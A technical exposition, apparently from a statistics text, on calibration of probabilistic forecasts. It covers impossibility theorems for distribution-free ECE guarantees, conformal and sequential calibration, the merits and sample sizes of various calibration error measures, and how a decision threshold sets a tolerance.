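Platt scaling has no distribution-free guarantee on the ECE, and no proof could provide one. Suppose that 1,000 patients all have different scores, and that about half of them have the event, with no visible pattern. They could come from a population in which every patient has a 50% chance of the event. They could also come from one in which the range of scores is divided into billions of thin slices, and the event always happens in half of them, scattered irregularly, and never in the rest. Samples of 1,000 patients from the two populations would look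 the same, because hardly any slice would contain two patients.

In both cases Platt scaling would give everyone a forecast near 50%, with small differences between patients. In the first population, these forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. In the second, each score gets its own forecast, but the true frequency at that score is either 0 or 1, so the ECE is about 0.5. Histogram binning gives well-calibrated forecasts in both populations, because each bin covers a huge number of slices, the event happens to about half of the patients in it, and they all receive the same forecast of about 50%.

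Gupta and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Suppose a method always gives different forecasts to cases with different scores, as Platt scaling, temperature scaling and a three-parameter variant called beta calibration do. Then it cannot have a distribution-free guarantee whose margin shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The proof has three steps:

1. If the forecast is within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − α, then the range from ε below the forecast to ε above it is a confidence interval for the true frequency at that score.
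2. The interval has to work in populations like the one with thin slices, where the true frequency at a score is the same as the outcome. The data can't distinguish that population from the one in which everyone has a 50% chance. In that population too, the interval must therefore contain a new patient's outcome, 0 or 1, with probability 1 − α.
3. There the outcome is a coin flip. An interval shorter than 1 contains at most one of the two possible outcomes, so it contains the actual one at most half the time. For any α below one half, that is not enough, so ε must be at least 0.5.

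A forecaster who always announced 50% would achieve a margin of 0.5 without any data.

Rossellini and colleagues extend the result to every fitting method, including those that don't start from a score. Suppose a method guarantees an ECE of at most c, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every population. Then its forecasts must be mostly piecewise constant, meaning that a limited number of values accounts for most cases. More exactly, in any population, at most n² different values account for a share 1 − γ of the cases, with probability at least

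1 − 2e(c + δ + 1/n)/v.

Here e is 2.718, and v is γ times the average variance of the outcome among the most predictable share γ of cases.

The proof uses a list of n² cases drawn from the population and treats the list as a population itself, so the guarantee must hold for it too. The modeller fits the model to n cases drawn at random from the list, which leaves nearly all of the list unseen. If almost every case on the list had a different forecast, the true frequency at almost every forecast would be the outcome of a single case. The ECE would then be about as large as the average gap between forecasts and individual outcomes, which can't be small when outcomes are hard to predict. So for the guarantee to hold, many cases must share forecasts.

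The theorem is less restrictive than it may sound. Suppose the outcomes are coin flips, n is 10,000, c and δ are both 0.001, and γ is one half. Then, with probability at least 91%, half of the cases share at most 100 million forecast values. For a looser guarantee, with c = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a negative probability, so the theorem sets no limit. Having few forecast values is not sufficient either. Rounding the output of Platt scaling to whole percentages leaves only 101 values, but the pump forecasts would still be wrong by about six points.

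Neither theorem shows that smooth models are badly calibrated in practice. The frequency of a disease doesn't usually jump between 0 and 1 when a risk score changes in the sixth decimal place. A modeller who assumes that the frequency changes gradually, or that it follows a logistic curve, can have a guarantee for a smooth model, but the guarantee depends on that assumption.

Another option is to accept a weaker measure, cutoff calibration error. Rossellini and colleagues describe a procedure that works with any model. The modeller trains the model on half of the data, estimates its cutoff calibration error on the other half, and keeps it only if the estimate is below the tolerance by a safety margin. Otherwise the modeller forecasts the base rate. The guarantee is valid, but for a tolerance of 0.05 and 90% confidence, the procedure always returns the base rate with fewer than about 403,000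 cases, because the safety margin is larger than the tolerance.

### Guarantees on average over samples

Some methods have a guarantee that is exact even for small samples, but only on average over the samples the modeller might have drawn. The oldest example is Student's t prediction interval. Suppose an engineer measures the strength of 10 cables and wants an interval that will contain the strength of the next one with 95% probability. If strengths are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the interval μ ± 1.96σ has that probability. But the engineer knows only the sample mean x̄ and the sample standard deviation s, and the interval x̄ ± 1.96s contains the next strength only about 90.5% of the time.

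The plug-in interval is too narrow because it ignores the errors in x̄ and s. The t interval allows for both:

x̄ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n),

where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For 10 cables t is 2.26, so the interval is x̄ ± 2.37s. If the data are normal, its coverage is exactly 95%, whatever μ and σ are.

That 95% is an average over all the samples of 10 that the engineer might have measured. In 10% of those samples, s is less than 0.68σ, so the interval extends less than 1.61σ on each side and covers at most 89% of future cables, even if x̄ equals the true mean. Other samples give intervals that cover more than 99%, and the engineer can't tell which kind of sample this one is.

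Conformal prediction achieves something similar without assuming a normal distribution. In its simplest form, the modeller fits any model and then computes its absolute errors on 100 further cases. The 90% interval for a new case is the forecast plus or minus the 91st smallest of these errors. The new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking of all the errors, so the interval contains the outcome with probability 91/101, or 90.1%.

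This, too, is an average over samples, and the true coverage varies from one set of 100 cases to another. If no errors are tied, it follows a beta distribution with parameters 91 and 10, whose standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. In 95% of samples, the true coverage of the "90%" interval lies between 84% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. A modeller who wants a guarantee for most samples can use a larger error. With 100 cases, using the 95th smallest error gives a true coverage of at least 90% in about 94% of samples, but the intervals are wider.

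Conformal prediction is less useful for yes-or-no events, because it gives a set of possible outcomes rather than a probability. Gupta and colleagues point out that if the event is a coin flip, sets that contain the outcome 90% of the time must include both "yes" and "no" in at least 80% of cases.

Venn-Abers predictors give two probabilities for each case. The modeller adds the new case to the earlier ones as if the event had not happened, runs isotonic regression, and reads off the new case's forecast, then repeats this as if the event had happened. One of the two assumptions is correct. Its forecast is the frequency of the event in the new case's group, counting the new case's true outcome, and the new case is equally likely to be any member of that group, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated on average over samples. The modeller can't tell which forecast is the calibrated one until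 the outcome is known, and merging the two into one number gives up the exact guarantee.

The two probabilities are not a confidence interval. The engineer in the previous section had 100 components in a single group, 30 of which failed, so the two probabilities are 30/101 and 31/101, or 29.7% and 30.7%. They are one percentage point apart, but the observed frequency typically misses the true one by nearly four. As the number of components n grows, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks like 1/n, much faster than the sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

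### Guarantees for sequences

Every guarantee so far depends on the cases being independent draws from one population. A weather service that issues daily forecasts can't rely on that, because the weather on successive days is related and the climate changes. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a calibration guarantee is possible without this assumption.

They treat forecasting as a game over T rounds. In each round the forecaster announces a probability, and at the same moment an adversary, who knows all the earlier rounds, decides whether the event happens. The total calibration error is

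Σ |m(p) − p·n(p)|,

where n(p) is the number of times the forecaster announced p, m(p) is the number of those times that the event happened, and the sum is over all the forecasts used. Dividing by T gives the average gap between forecast and observed frequency in the record. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected total below a constant times T^(2/3), so the average gap shrinks like T^(−1/3) whatever the adversary does.

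The forecaster has to randomize. If the adversary could predict the next forecast, it could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast value would be wrong by at least 50 points. A later proof by Sergiu Hart shows why a randomized method exists. A forecaster who knew the adversary's probability for the next round could announce it, rounded to a fixed grid. By the minimax theorem of game theory, some randomized method must do as well on average without that knowledge.

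Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, explains where the exponent 2/3 comes from. Suppose the forecaster uses m evenly spaced probabilities over T rounds. Rounding to the nearest one adds at most T/m to the calibration error. Chance adds about √(T/m) for each of the m probabilities, or √(mT) in total. The sum is smallest when m is about T^(1/3), and both parts are then of order T^(2/3). Choosing the number of groups in a fixed sample involves the same trade-off.

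The exponent was the best known until Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that a slightly smaller one is possible, without working out its value. They link calibration to a game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other writes a plus or a minus in it, and may erase minuses to its left and pluses to its right. Roughly, a sign marks a forecast value whose error has built up in one direction, and erasing the sign means that later rounds have let the forecaster cancel that error. A strategy that leaves few signs can be turned into a forecasting method with a small calibration error.

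With a better strategy for this game, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, obtained the first explicit exponent below 2/3, which is 0.662942288. In the other direction, Dagan and colleagues proved that no method can achieve an exponent below 0.54389. Here is what these exponents imply for the average gap per round if the unknown constants in front of them are all set to 1:

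| Rounds | Foster and Vohra's bound | Dai and Fishelson's bound | No method can do better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.043 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 | 0.0018 |

The new exponent is an important theoretical result, but it would make little difference to a forecaster.

For more forgiving measures, the best rate is known. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that the total for one such measure, which treats nearby forecasts as almost the same, must grow like √T against the worst adversary. The adversary in the proof makes the event more likely when it has recently happened more often than forecast, and less likely in the opposite case. This makes it harder for a forecaster to cancel past errors by shifting later forecasts slightly up or down. Independent coin flips are not enough to prove the bound, because they leave the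 forecaster free to make these corrections.

A method that needs no randomization can keep the calibration distance, the total amount by which the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated, below 2√T + 1 for every possible sequence of T rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, that is an average of at most about 0.064 per forecast. This guarantee applies to the forecasts already made and doesn't imply that the next one will be close to any true frequency.

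Most of the other results for sequences describe only how fast the error vanishes as T grows. That rate is of little use for judging one sample, partly because it leaves out the constant. The bound for isotonic regression, 34.9/√n, also goes to zero, but for 1,000 cases it is 1.1.

A guarantee in the limit can also be weaker than it looks, because how quickly the error shrinks may depend on the population. In the population with thin slices, a modeller could draw a smooth curve through local averages of the outcomes, using windows that narrow as data accumulate. The curve's calibration error would eventually vanish, but only after each slice contained many cases. With a billion slices, that would take many billions of cases. The slices could be thinner still, so no sample size is large enough for every population.

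## Choosing a measure of calibration error

When no guarantee applies, or the guaranteed margin is too wide to be useful, the modeller has to measure calibration error on a validation sample. The common measures summarize the gaps between the forecasts p and the calibration function g(p) in one or two numbers. They differ in which errors they leave out and in how much random variation in the sample adds to the result.

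### Overall level and spread

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the forecasts:

O/E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ.

In the rain table, 117 days were wet and the forecaster expected 116.5, a ratio of 1.004. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts are too low on average. Estimating the ratio doesn't take much data, since with 100 expected events its standard deviation is at most about 0.1. But forecasts that are too high can cancel out forecasts that are too low. For the pumps that run hot or vibrate, the ratio is exactly 1 even though every forecast is wrong by 5.8 percentage points.

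The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the forecasts:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of p.

The slope is b. The intercept is a, estimated again with b fixed at 1 so that it describes only the overall level. Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R, includes an example of a model with four predictors, fitted to 1,000 synthetic cases and checked on 500 more. The intercept is 0.22, so the odds of the event are about 1.25 times the forecast odds, and a 50% forecast should be nearer 56%. The slope is 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.98.

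Much of the apparent overconfidence may be chance, although a slope like that would normally indicate overfitting. Both samples came from the same process, the earlier shrinkage formula gives 0.99 for this model, and a slope estimated from even 500 cases is imprecise.

Errors can also cancel in the intercept and slope. *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* reports a slope of 1.000 and an intercept of 0.000 on the fitting sample, which the standard fitting method ensures. Yet the forecasts differed from a smoothed calibration curve by 0.038 on average and by up to 0.128. The paper reports the same slope and intercept for its validation patients, which is very unlikely unless the researchers refitted the model to those patients.

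### Smoothed curves

A smoothed calibration curve estimates g(p) at each forecast from the outcomes of cases with similar forecasts. Common methods are loess, which fits a small weighted regression around each point, and splines, which join several curved pieces. The integrated calibration index (ICI), which some software calls Eavg, is the average distance between the forecasts and the estimated curve ĝ:

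ICI = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − ĝ(pᵢ)|.

The ICI is the mean absolute difference between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies estimated by a smoothed calibration curve. E50 and E90 are the median and 90th percentile of those differences, and Emax is the largest. In the CalibrationCurves example, the ICI is 0.047 and Emax is 0.083. The ICI can detect errors that the calibration slope does not, and it is in the same units as the forecasts. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* reports simulations in which the ICI, E50 and E90 all rose as the validation population departed from the one used for fitting.

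The ICI depends on how smooth the fitted calibration curve is. A curve that follows the data closely also fits their noise, so even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ICI. A very smooth curve can miss real bends.

A related measure, the estimated calibration index, averages the squared distances and rescales them to run from 0 to 100. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* warns that models with values as low as 1.67 have been poorly calibrated. This is less surprising in the original units, where 1.67 corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 13 percentage points.

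### The reliability term of the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)². In the population it is the sum of two parts:

E[(p − g(p))²] + E[g(p)(1 − g(p))].

The first part is the reliability term, which equals the squared ECE. The second measures how unpredictable the outcomes remain once the forecast is known, and is smaller for forecasts that separate the cases well.

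The whole score is therefore a poor measure of calibration. Suppose an event happens in half of all cases. A forecaster who always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster, who announces 90% whenever the event will happen and 10% whenever it won't, has a much better score of 0.01, although every forecast is off by 10 points. The reliability term ranks the two correctly, with 0 for the first and 0.01 for the second, but estimating it requires an estimate of g(p), usually from bins.

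### Binned ECE and the contribution of chance

The usual estimate of ECE in machine learning also comes from bins. With nₖ cases in bin k, an average forecast p̄ₖ and an observed frequency ȳₖ, it is

binned ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls this the measure that scientific publications commonly report. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 equal-width bins as the usual choice. When a model chooses among many answers, the forecast is typically its confidence in its first choice, and the event is that this choice is correct.

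In the rain table, the observed numbers of wet days differ from the expected numbers by 3, 4, 3, 2 and 0.5. The total is 12.5 days out of 365, so the binned ECE is 0.034. The forecaster in that table is perfectly calibrated, so the whole 0.034 is due to chance. Chance deviations don't cancel between bins because the ECE adds up their absolute values.

This bias can be calculated for a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 forecasts, 100 in each of ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.45 × 0.55/100), or 0.050, in the 45% bin and 0.022 in the 5% bin. The standard deviation averages 0.040 over the ten bins. As before, the average miss is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the expected binned ECE is 0.80 × 0.040, or about 0.03. A reported ECE of 0.03 from this many forecasts is therefore consistent with perfect calibration.

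It may also reflect a real error. The binned ECE of the perfect forecaster varies between roughly 0.02 and 0.05 from sample to sample. The average for a forecaster whose every forecast is 3 points too low is about 0.041, well inside that range.

The contribution of chance grows in proportion to √(K/n) for K bins and n forecasts. For perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1, with equal numbers in each bin, the binned ECE averages about:

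| Forecasts | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

Two binned ECEs are therefore comparable only if they come from similar numbers of forecasts and bins. The same model can have a binned ECE three times as high when tested on 1,000 cases as when tested on 10,000.

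### Debiasing

An analyst who squares the gaps can subtract the contribution of chance. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) calculate in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that the squared binned ECE averages about K/(6n) for n perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1 and grouped into K bins. With ten bins and 1,000 forecasts, that is 0.0017, the square of 0.041. They also prove that the bias is at most K/n for any model.

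The correction, which comes from meteorology, replaces the squared gap in each bin by

(ȳₖ − p̄ₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1).

The subtracted term estimates the variance of the observed frequency, which is how much chance adds to the squared gap on average. For the rain table, the uncorrected sum is 0.0013 and the correction is 0.0022, so the debiased estimate is −0.0009. A squared error can't be negative, but an estimate that averages zero for a perfect forecaster must fall below zero in some samples. The negative estimate here means that the gaps are no larger than chance would produce.

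Kumar and colleagues show that debiasing also reduces the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error. For a model with B possible forecasts, the number needed to estimate it to within half its value grows like √B with the correction and like B without it, apart from a logarithmic factor. On a standard set of small photographs, the debiased estimates were closer to the error measured on all the test data, especially with many bins or few cases. For the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they propose a correction that worked well in experiments but has no proof.

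### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binned ECE can also be far too low. Suppose half the cases in the 60–70% bin have a forecast of 62% and the other half 68%. The event happens in 72% of the first group and 58% of the second. Both forecasts are wrong by 10 points, but the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 65%, so the bin contributes nothing to the binned ECE. Debiasing doesn't help, because the errors cancel before the correction is applied.

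Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins and any model whose forecasts vary continuously and differ from case to case, there is a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49. With unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. This is why the measured error of their image classifier was at least twice as large with finer bins as with 15 bins.

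The number of bins is therefore a compromise, because wider bins let more errors cancel and narrower bins leave more to chance. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of cancellation. Half the cases get a forecast just below 50%, and the event never happens in them. The other half get a forecast just above 50%, and the event always happens. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two halves and the binned ECE is about 0.5. With an odd number, both halves fall in the middle bin, their errors cancel, and the binned ECE is 0.

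One rule for choosing the number of bins is to use about the cube root of n, the same order of magnitude that suits recalibration by grouping. Another is ECESweep, which adds bins for as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep for language models. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) states that binned ECE approaches the true ECE as the sample grows and the bins narrow, provided g(p) doesn't change too abruptly.

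The sample has to grow faster than the number of bins. If an analyst always puts 20 cases in each bin, the ratio of bins to cases, K/n, stays at 1/20. By Chatterjee and Barber's formula, the squared binned ECE of a perfect forecaster then averages 0.0083 at any sample size, or a root-mean-square error of 0.09. In their experiments, using 20 cases per bin gave an overestimate that persisted as the sample grew. Using ten bins gave far too low an estimate when g(p) oscillated rapidly. Using √n or the cube root of n bins gave accurate estimates once the sample was large enough, and more complicated curves needed larger samples.

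An analyst can also avoid bins by measuring how much recalibration would improve the forecasts. The reliability term equals the fall in the Brier score when g(p) replaces each forecast p, so the analyst can estimate g(p) on part of the validation sample and measure the fall on the rest. *V-ECE* (2026) extends this idea to absolute gaps and reports overconfidence and underconfidence separately. It was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for yes-or-no events on partly synthetic data. The estimate excludes any miscalibration that the recalibration step fails to find.

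### Why estimating ECE requires assumptions

No estimator of ECE can work for every population if the model's forecasts vary continuously. Chatterjee and Barber make this precise for the squared ECE. If the possible forecasts include some interval around a value c, then for any estimator there are populations in which its average is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily close to that. This bound is 0.125 at c = 0.5, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

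The reason is the thin slices described in the previous section. Suppose all forecasts lie very close to c. If the event has probability c at every forecast, the squared ECE is almost 0. If the event always happens in a share c of the slices and never in the rest, the squared ECE is about c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c). No estimator can distinguish these two populations, so every estimator must be wrong by at least half the difference between their squared ECEs in one of them.

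Requiring g(p) to be continuous doesn't avoid the problem, because a continuous function can still swing between 0 and 1 arbitrarily fast. But the result doesn't apply to a model with a limited number of forecast values, such as one from histogram binning.

Binning can lower the ECE in the population but can't raise it, so a binned ECE clearly larger than chance would produce is evidence of a large true ECE. A small binned ECE is evidence of a small true ECE only if the analyst assumes something about g(p).

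### Distance from calibration and cutoff calibration error

Some researchers have replaced ECE with measures that can be estimated from data in every population. Błasiok and colleagues define the distance from calibration as the average amount by which the forecasts would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. If the forecasts in their example with two kinds of case are 49.9% and 50.1%, the ECE is 0.499. Changing both forecasts to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001.

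The exact distance depends on the cases themselves, because the nearest calibrated model may give different forecasts to cases that now get the same one. An analyst who has only the forecasts and outcomes can determine the distance only roughly. Two populations can have identical forecasts and outcomes even though the distance is proportional to α in one and to α² in the other, for a small number α.

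The smooth calibration error is a measure that an analyst can compute. It is the largest possible average of w(p)(y − p), where the weight w(p) stays between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than p does. It lies within a factor of two, in either direction, of the smallest distance consistent with the forecasts and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues recommend a similar measure that is easier to compute, the Laplace kernel calibration error:

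√( (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yⱼ − pⱼ) exp(−|pᵢ − pⱼ|) ).

It compares every pair of cases and gives more weight to pairs with similar forecasts.

Analysts who prefer bins can add the bin width to the binned ECE. In the population, this sum is never smaller than the distance from calibration, because the width accounts for errors that cancel within bins. In small samples, however, the sum can be large even for a perfect forecaster. With ten bins, the width alone is 0.1. Using more bins reduces the width but increases the binned ECE that arises by chance. For a perfect forecaster with 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, the average sum is smallest with around 34 bins, where it is about 0.09.

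Cutoff calibration error, the measure that came with the guarantee for isotonic regression, looks at ranges of forecasts instead. Rossellini and colleagues define it as the largest value, over all intervals I, of

|E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}]|,

where 1{f(X) in I} is 1 if the forecast lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. This is the average gap within the interval multiplied by the share of cases there. To estimate it, the analyst sorts the cases by forecast, keeps a running total of yᵢ − pᵢ starting from zero, and divides the difference between the highest and lowest totals by n.

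For the pumps, the worst interval contains the two middle groups. They make up half of all pumps and their forecasts are 5.8 points too high, so the cutoff error is 0.029. Here is how the three measures compare:

| Population | ECE | Cutoff error | Distance from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps with the wrong form of model | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Two kinds of case, forecasts 49.9% and 50.1% | 0.499 | 0.25 | at most 0.001 |
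| Thin slices, forecasts all near 50% | about 0.5 | about 0 | about 0 |

Both replacements can be estimated because they ignore the thin slices. They give different results for the second row, which matters to someone who acts whenever a forecast exceeds 50%.

Neither measure requires an assumption about g(p), but the proven margins are wide. With 90% confidence, the estimated cutoff error is within 22.1/√n of the true one, so guaranteeing a margin of 0.05 takes about 196,000 cases. The estimate is usually much closer than that. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 1,000 evenly spread forecasts gets an estimate of about 0.02, so this measure too is biased upward in finite samples.

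### Comparing neighbours with rankECE

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins, called rankECE. If two cases have the same forecast p and independent outcomes Y and Y′, the average of (Y − p)(Y′ − p) is exactly (g(p) − p)², because chance errors in two independent outcomes are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. Two cases rarely have exactly the same forecast, so rankECE sorts the cases and compares each with its neighbour:

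rankECE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁).

The sum runs over the n − 1 pairs of neighbours. Here it is for six invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast | Product with next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | |

The products add up to 0.47, and dividing by 6 gives 0.078, the square of 0.28. Most of the total comes from two pairs of events. The events with forecasts of 20% and 30% both happened, and neither of those with forecasts of 70% and 80% did, which suggests overconfidence. But six cases are weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same forecasts would get 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.062.

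The expected value of rankECE is never larger than the squared ECE. The difference is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total variation of the gap g(p) − p, the sum of all its rises and falls as p goes from 0 to 1. If g(p) never falls as the forecast rises, V is at most 2, so with 1,000 cases the difference is at most 0.003. With thin slices, V is so large that the bound is useless, as the impossibility result implies.

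Chatterjee and Barber show the advantage of rankECE over bins using an example in which the gap alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, completing 25 cycles over the range of forecasts. The squared ECE is 0.04. With ten bins, the squared binned ECE is at most 0.016 wherever the analyst places them, even with unlimited data. With 10,000 cases, the expected rankECE is at least 0.038.

They also tested four language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Averaged over 100 repetitions, rankECE was closer to the reference value than the binned estimates were. The reference was itself a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, so the test couldn't detect miscalibration on a scale finer than the reference's bins.

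The main weakness of rankECE is that a single estimate can be far off, which averages over repetitions also don't show. For a perfect forecaster with n = 1,000 evenly spread forecasts, its standard deviation is √(1/(30n)), or 0.0058, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.076. The debiased estimate with ten bins has a standard deviation of 0.0008, which corresponds to 0.029. With rankECE, it takes about 21,000 cases for a root-mean-square error of 0.05 to be two standard deviations from zero. For smaller samples, a debiased binned estimate is usually the better choice unless you have reason to expect the calibration gap to oscillate.

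### Certified upper bounds

An analyst who must show that ECE is small needs an upper bound that holds with high probability. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives two. For both, the analyst estimates the curve g(p) on one part of the data and computes the average distance between the forecasts and the estimated curve on the rest. The bound is that distance plus margins for chance and for error in the estimated curve.

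The first bound assumes that the total variation of g(p) is below a known limit. The analyst finds the bins from the data by fitting a step function with a penalty on each rise and fall. If a higher forecast never means a lower true frequency, the limit is 1. Ciosek and colleagues consider this reasonable for a trained classifier but acknowledge that no finite sample can verify it.

The second bound needs no assumption about the original model because it applies to a modified version, which adds a small random amount to every forecast, typically around 0.016 in the experiments. Each new forecast then mixes cases from a range of old ones, which averages out differences between narrow ranges of forecasts. Whatever the original calibration function, the new one has a slope of at most 32 and limited curvature, so a smoothed curve can follow it with a known margin of error.

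This perturbation had almost no effect on how well the models ranked cases in two text-classification tasks and one image task. However, the same patient could get slightly different forecasts on two occasions. The certificate also applies only to the perturbed forecasts, so a hospital that relies on it has to use those forecasts rather than the original ones.

Ciosek and colleagues compared the bounds on four synthetic calibration functions for which they knew the true ECE. The perturbation method gave the tightest bounds on these and on four real datasets, but the bound came within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error only with about ten million cases. In theory, this gap shrinks like n^(−1/3), where n is the number of cases, so halving it takes eight times as much data. For the method that assumes bounded variation, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the gap takes 16 times as much.

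Ordinary binned ECE did very well on three of the four synthetic functions. Its error on the fourth stayed large and did not fall as the sample grew. An analyst with real data can't tell which kind of function they have.

Certifying a model takes far fewer cases when it has few forecast values, but its forecasts are somewhat less sharp. Histogram binning with ten bins, for example, needs only the 66,000 cases given earlier for a margin of 0.02.

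### Truthful measures

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) point out in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that earlier measures are not truthful, because a forecaster can get a lower measured error by hiding information and announcing the same number for everyone.

Suppose an examiner draws 1,000 cases from a population whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and computes the binned ECE with ten bins. A forecaster who reports every true probability gets 0.031 on average. One who reports 50% for every case gets 0.013, because all the cases fall in one bin and their chance errors cancel. Reporting 51% for every case is miscalibrated, but it still scores better than reporting the true probabilities, at about 0.015. A company that selects the model with the lowest binned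 ECE will therefore tend to favour uninformative models, even if no forecaster is dishonest.

Hartline and colleagues show that a small change is enough to fix the problem. The analyst sorts the forecasts, breaks ties at random, puts equal numbers in each bin and squares the gaps. With K bins this gives

(K/n²) Σₖ (Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ))²,

where the inner sum covers the cases in bin k. The expected squared total in a bin is the variance of its outcomes plus the square of any difference between the total forecast and the total true probability. Variances of independent outcomes add, so their sum over all the bins is the same however the forecaster's reports arrange the cases. A false report therefore can't reduce the part due to chance, and it can only increase the rest. In the example, the honest forecaster now gets 0.0017 and the one who always announces 50% gets 0.0025.

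Their main proposal, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the forecasts at a cutoff, squares the total error on each side, adds the two squares, divides by n², and averages the result over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. It doesn't require choosing a number of bins, and small changes in the forecasts change it only slightly. For cases drawn at random, reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the lowest expected error. In the example, the honest forecaster gets 0.00017 and the constant one gets 0.00025. These numbers have no simple interpretation in percentage points, so the measure is better for comparing models than for describing one.

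The argument relies on the outcomes being independent. For forecasts made in sequence, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a measure is truthful if announcing each event's probability given all earlier outcomes minimizes the expected error, however the outcomes depend on each other. The Brier score is also truthful, but it measures overall accuracy, so it doesn't go to zero for a calibrated forecaster.

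### Matching the measure to the task

The sample sizes below are rough and assume forecasts spread widely between 0 and 1. Rare events need more cases.

| Task | Measure | Validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether forecasts are too high or too low overall | Observed-to-expected ratio or calibration intercept | Enough for about 100 events |
| Find out whether forecasts are too extreme | Calibration slope | At least 500, and more for a precise estimate |
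| See where on the scale the errors lie | Smoothed calibration curve with the ICI | 1,000 or more |
| Estimate the typical size of the error | Debiased squared ECE with about ∛n bins | 1,000 or more |
| Compare with published results in machine learning | Binned ECE with the same bins and a similar sample size | 10,000 or more, where chance adds about 0.01 |
| Choose between models or reward forecasters | Squared ECE with equal numbers per bin, or the averaged two-bin error, together with the Brier score | 1,000 or more |
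| Treat nearly identical forecasts as the same | Smooth or Laplace kernel calibration error | 1,000 or more |
| Look for errors that change direction often along the scale | rankECE | 20,000 or more |
| Bound the error over every range of forecasts without assumptions | Cutoff calibration error | About 196,000 for a margin of 0.05 |
| Certify a small ECE for a model with ten forecast values | Observed frequency at each value, with a margin | About 66,000 for a margin of 0.02 |
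| Certify a small ECE for a model with continuous forecasts | Upper bound after a small perturbation | About 10 million for a margin of 0.01 to 0.02 |

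## Setting a tolerance from the decision the forecast serves

How much calibration error is acceptable depends on what people do with the forecasts and how much harm their mistakes cause, so none of these measures comes with a tolerance. An ECE of 0.02 may be harmless in one use and ruinous in another. If the forecasts serve a decision and we know how much harm each kind of mistake causes, we can derive a tolerance from that.

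### One decision with one threshold

Suppose a hospital can give patients extra monitoring after an operation. Monitoring a patient who would have had no complication is a false alarm and costs C. Failing to monitor a patient who has one is a miss and costs M. If complications occur with frequency g among patients with a certain forecast, monitoring them costs C(1 − g) each on average, and not monitoring them costs Mg. Monitoring is the cheaper choice when g is above

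τ = C/(C + M).

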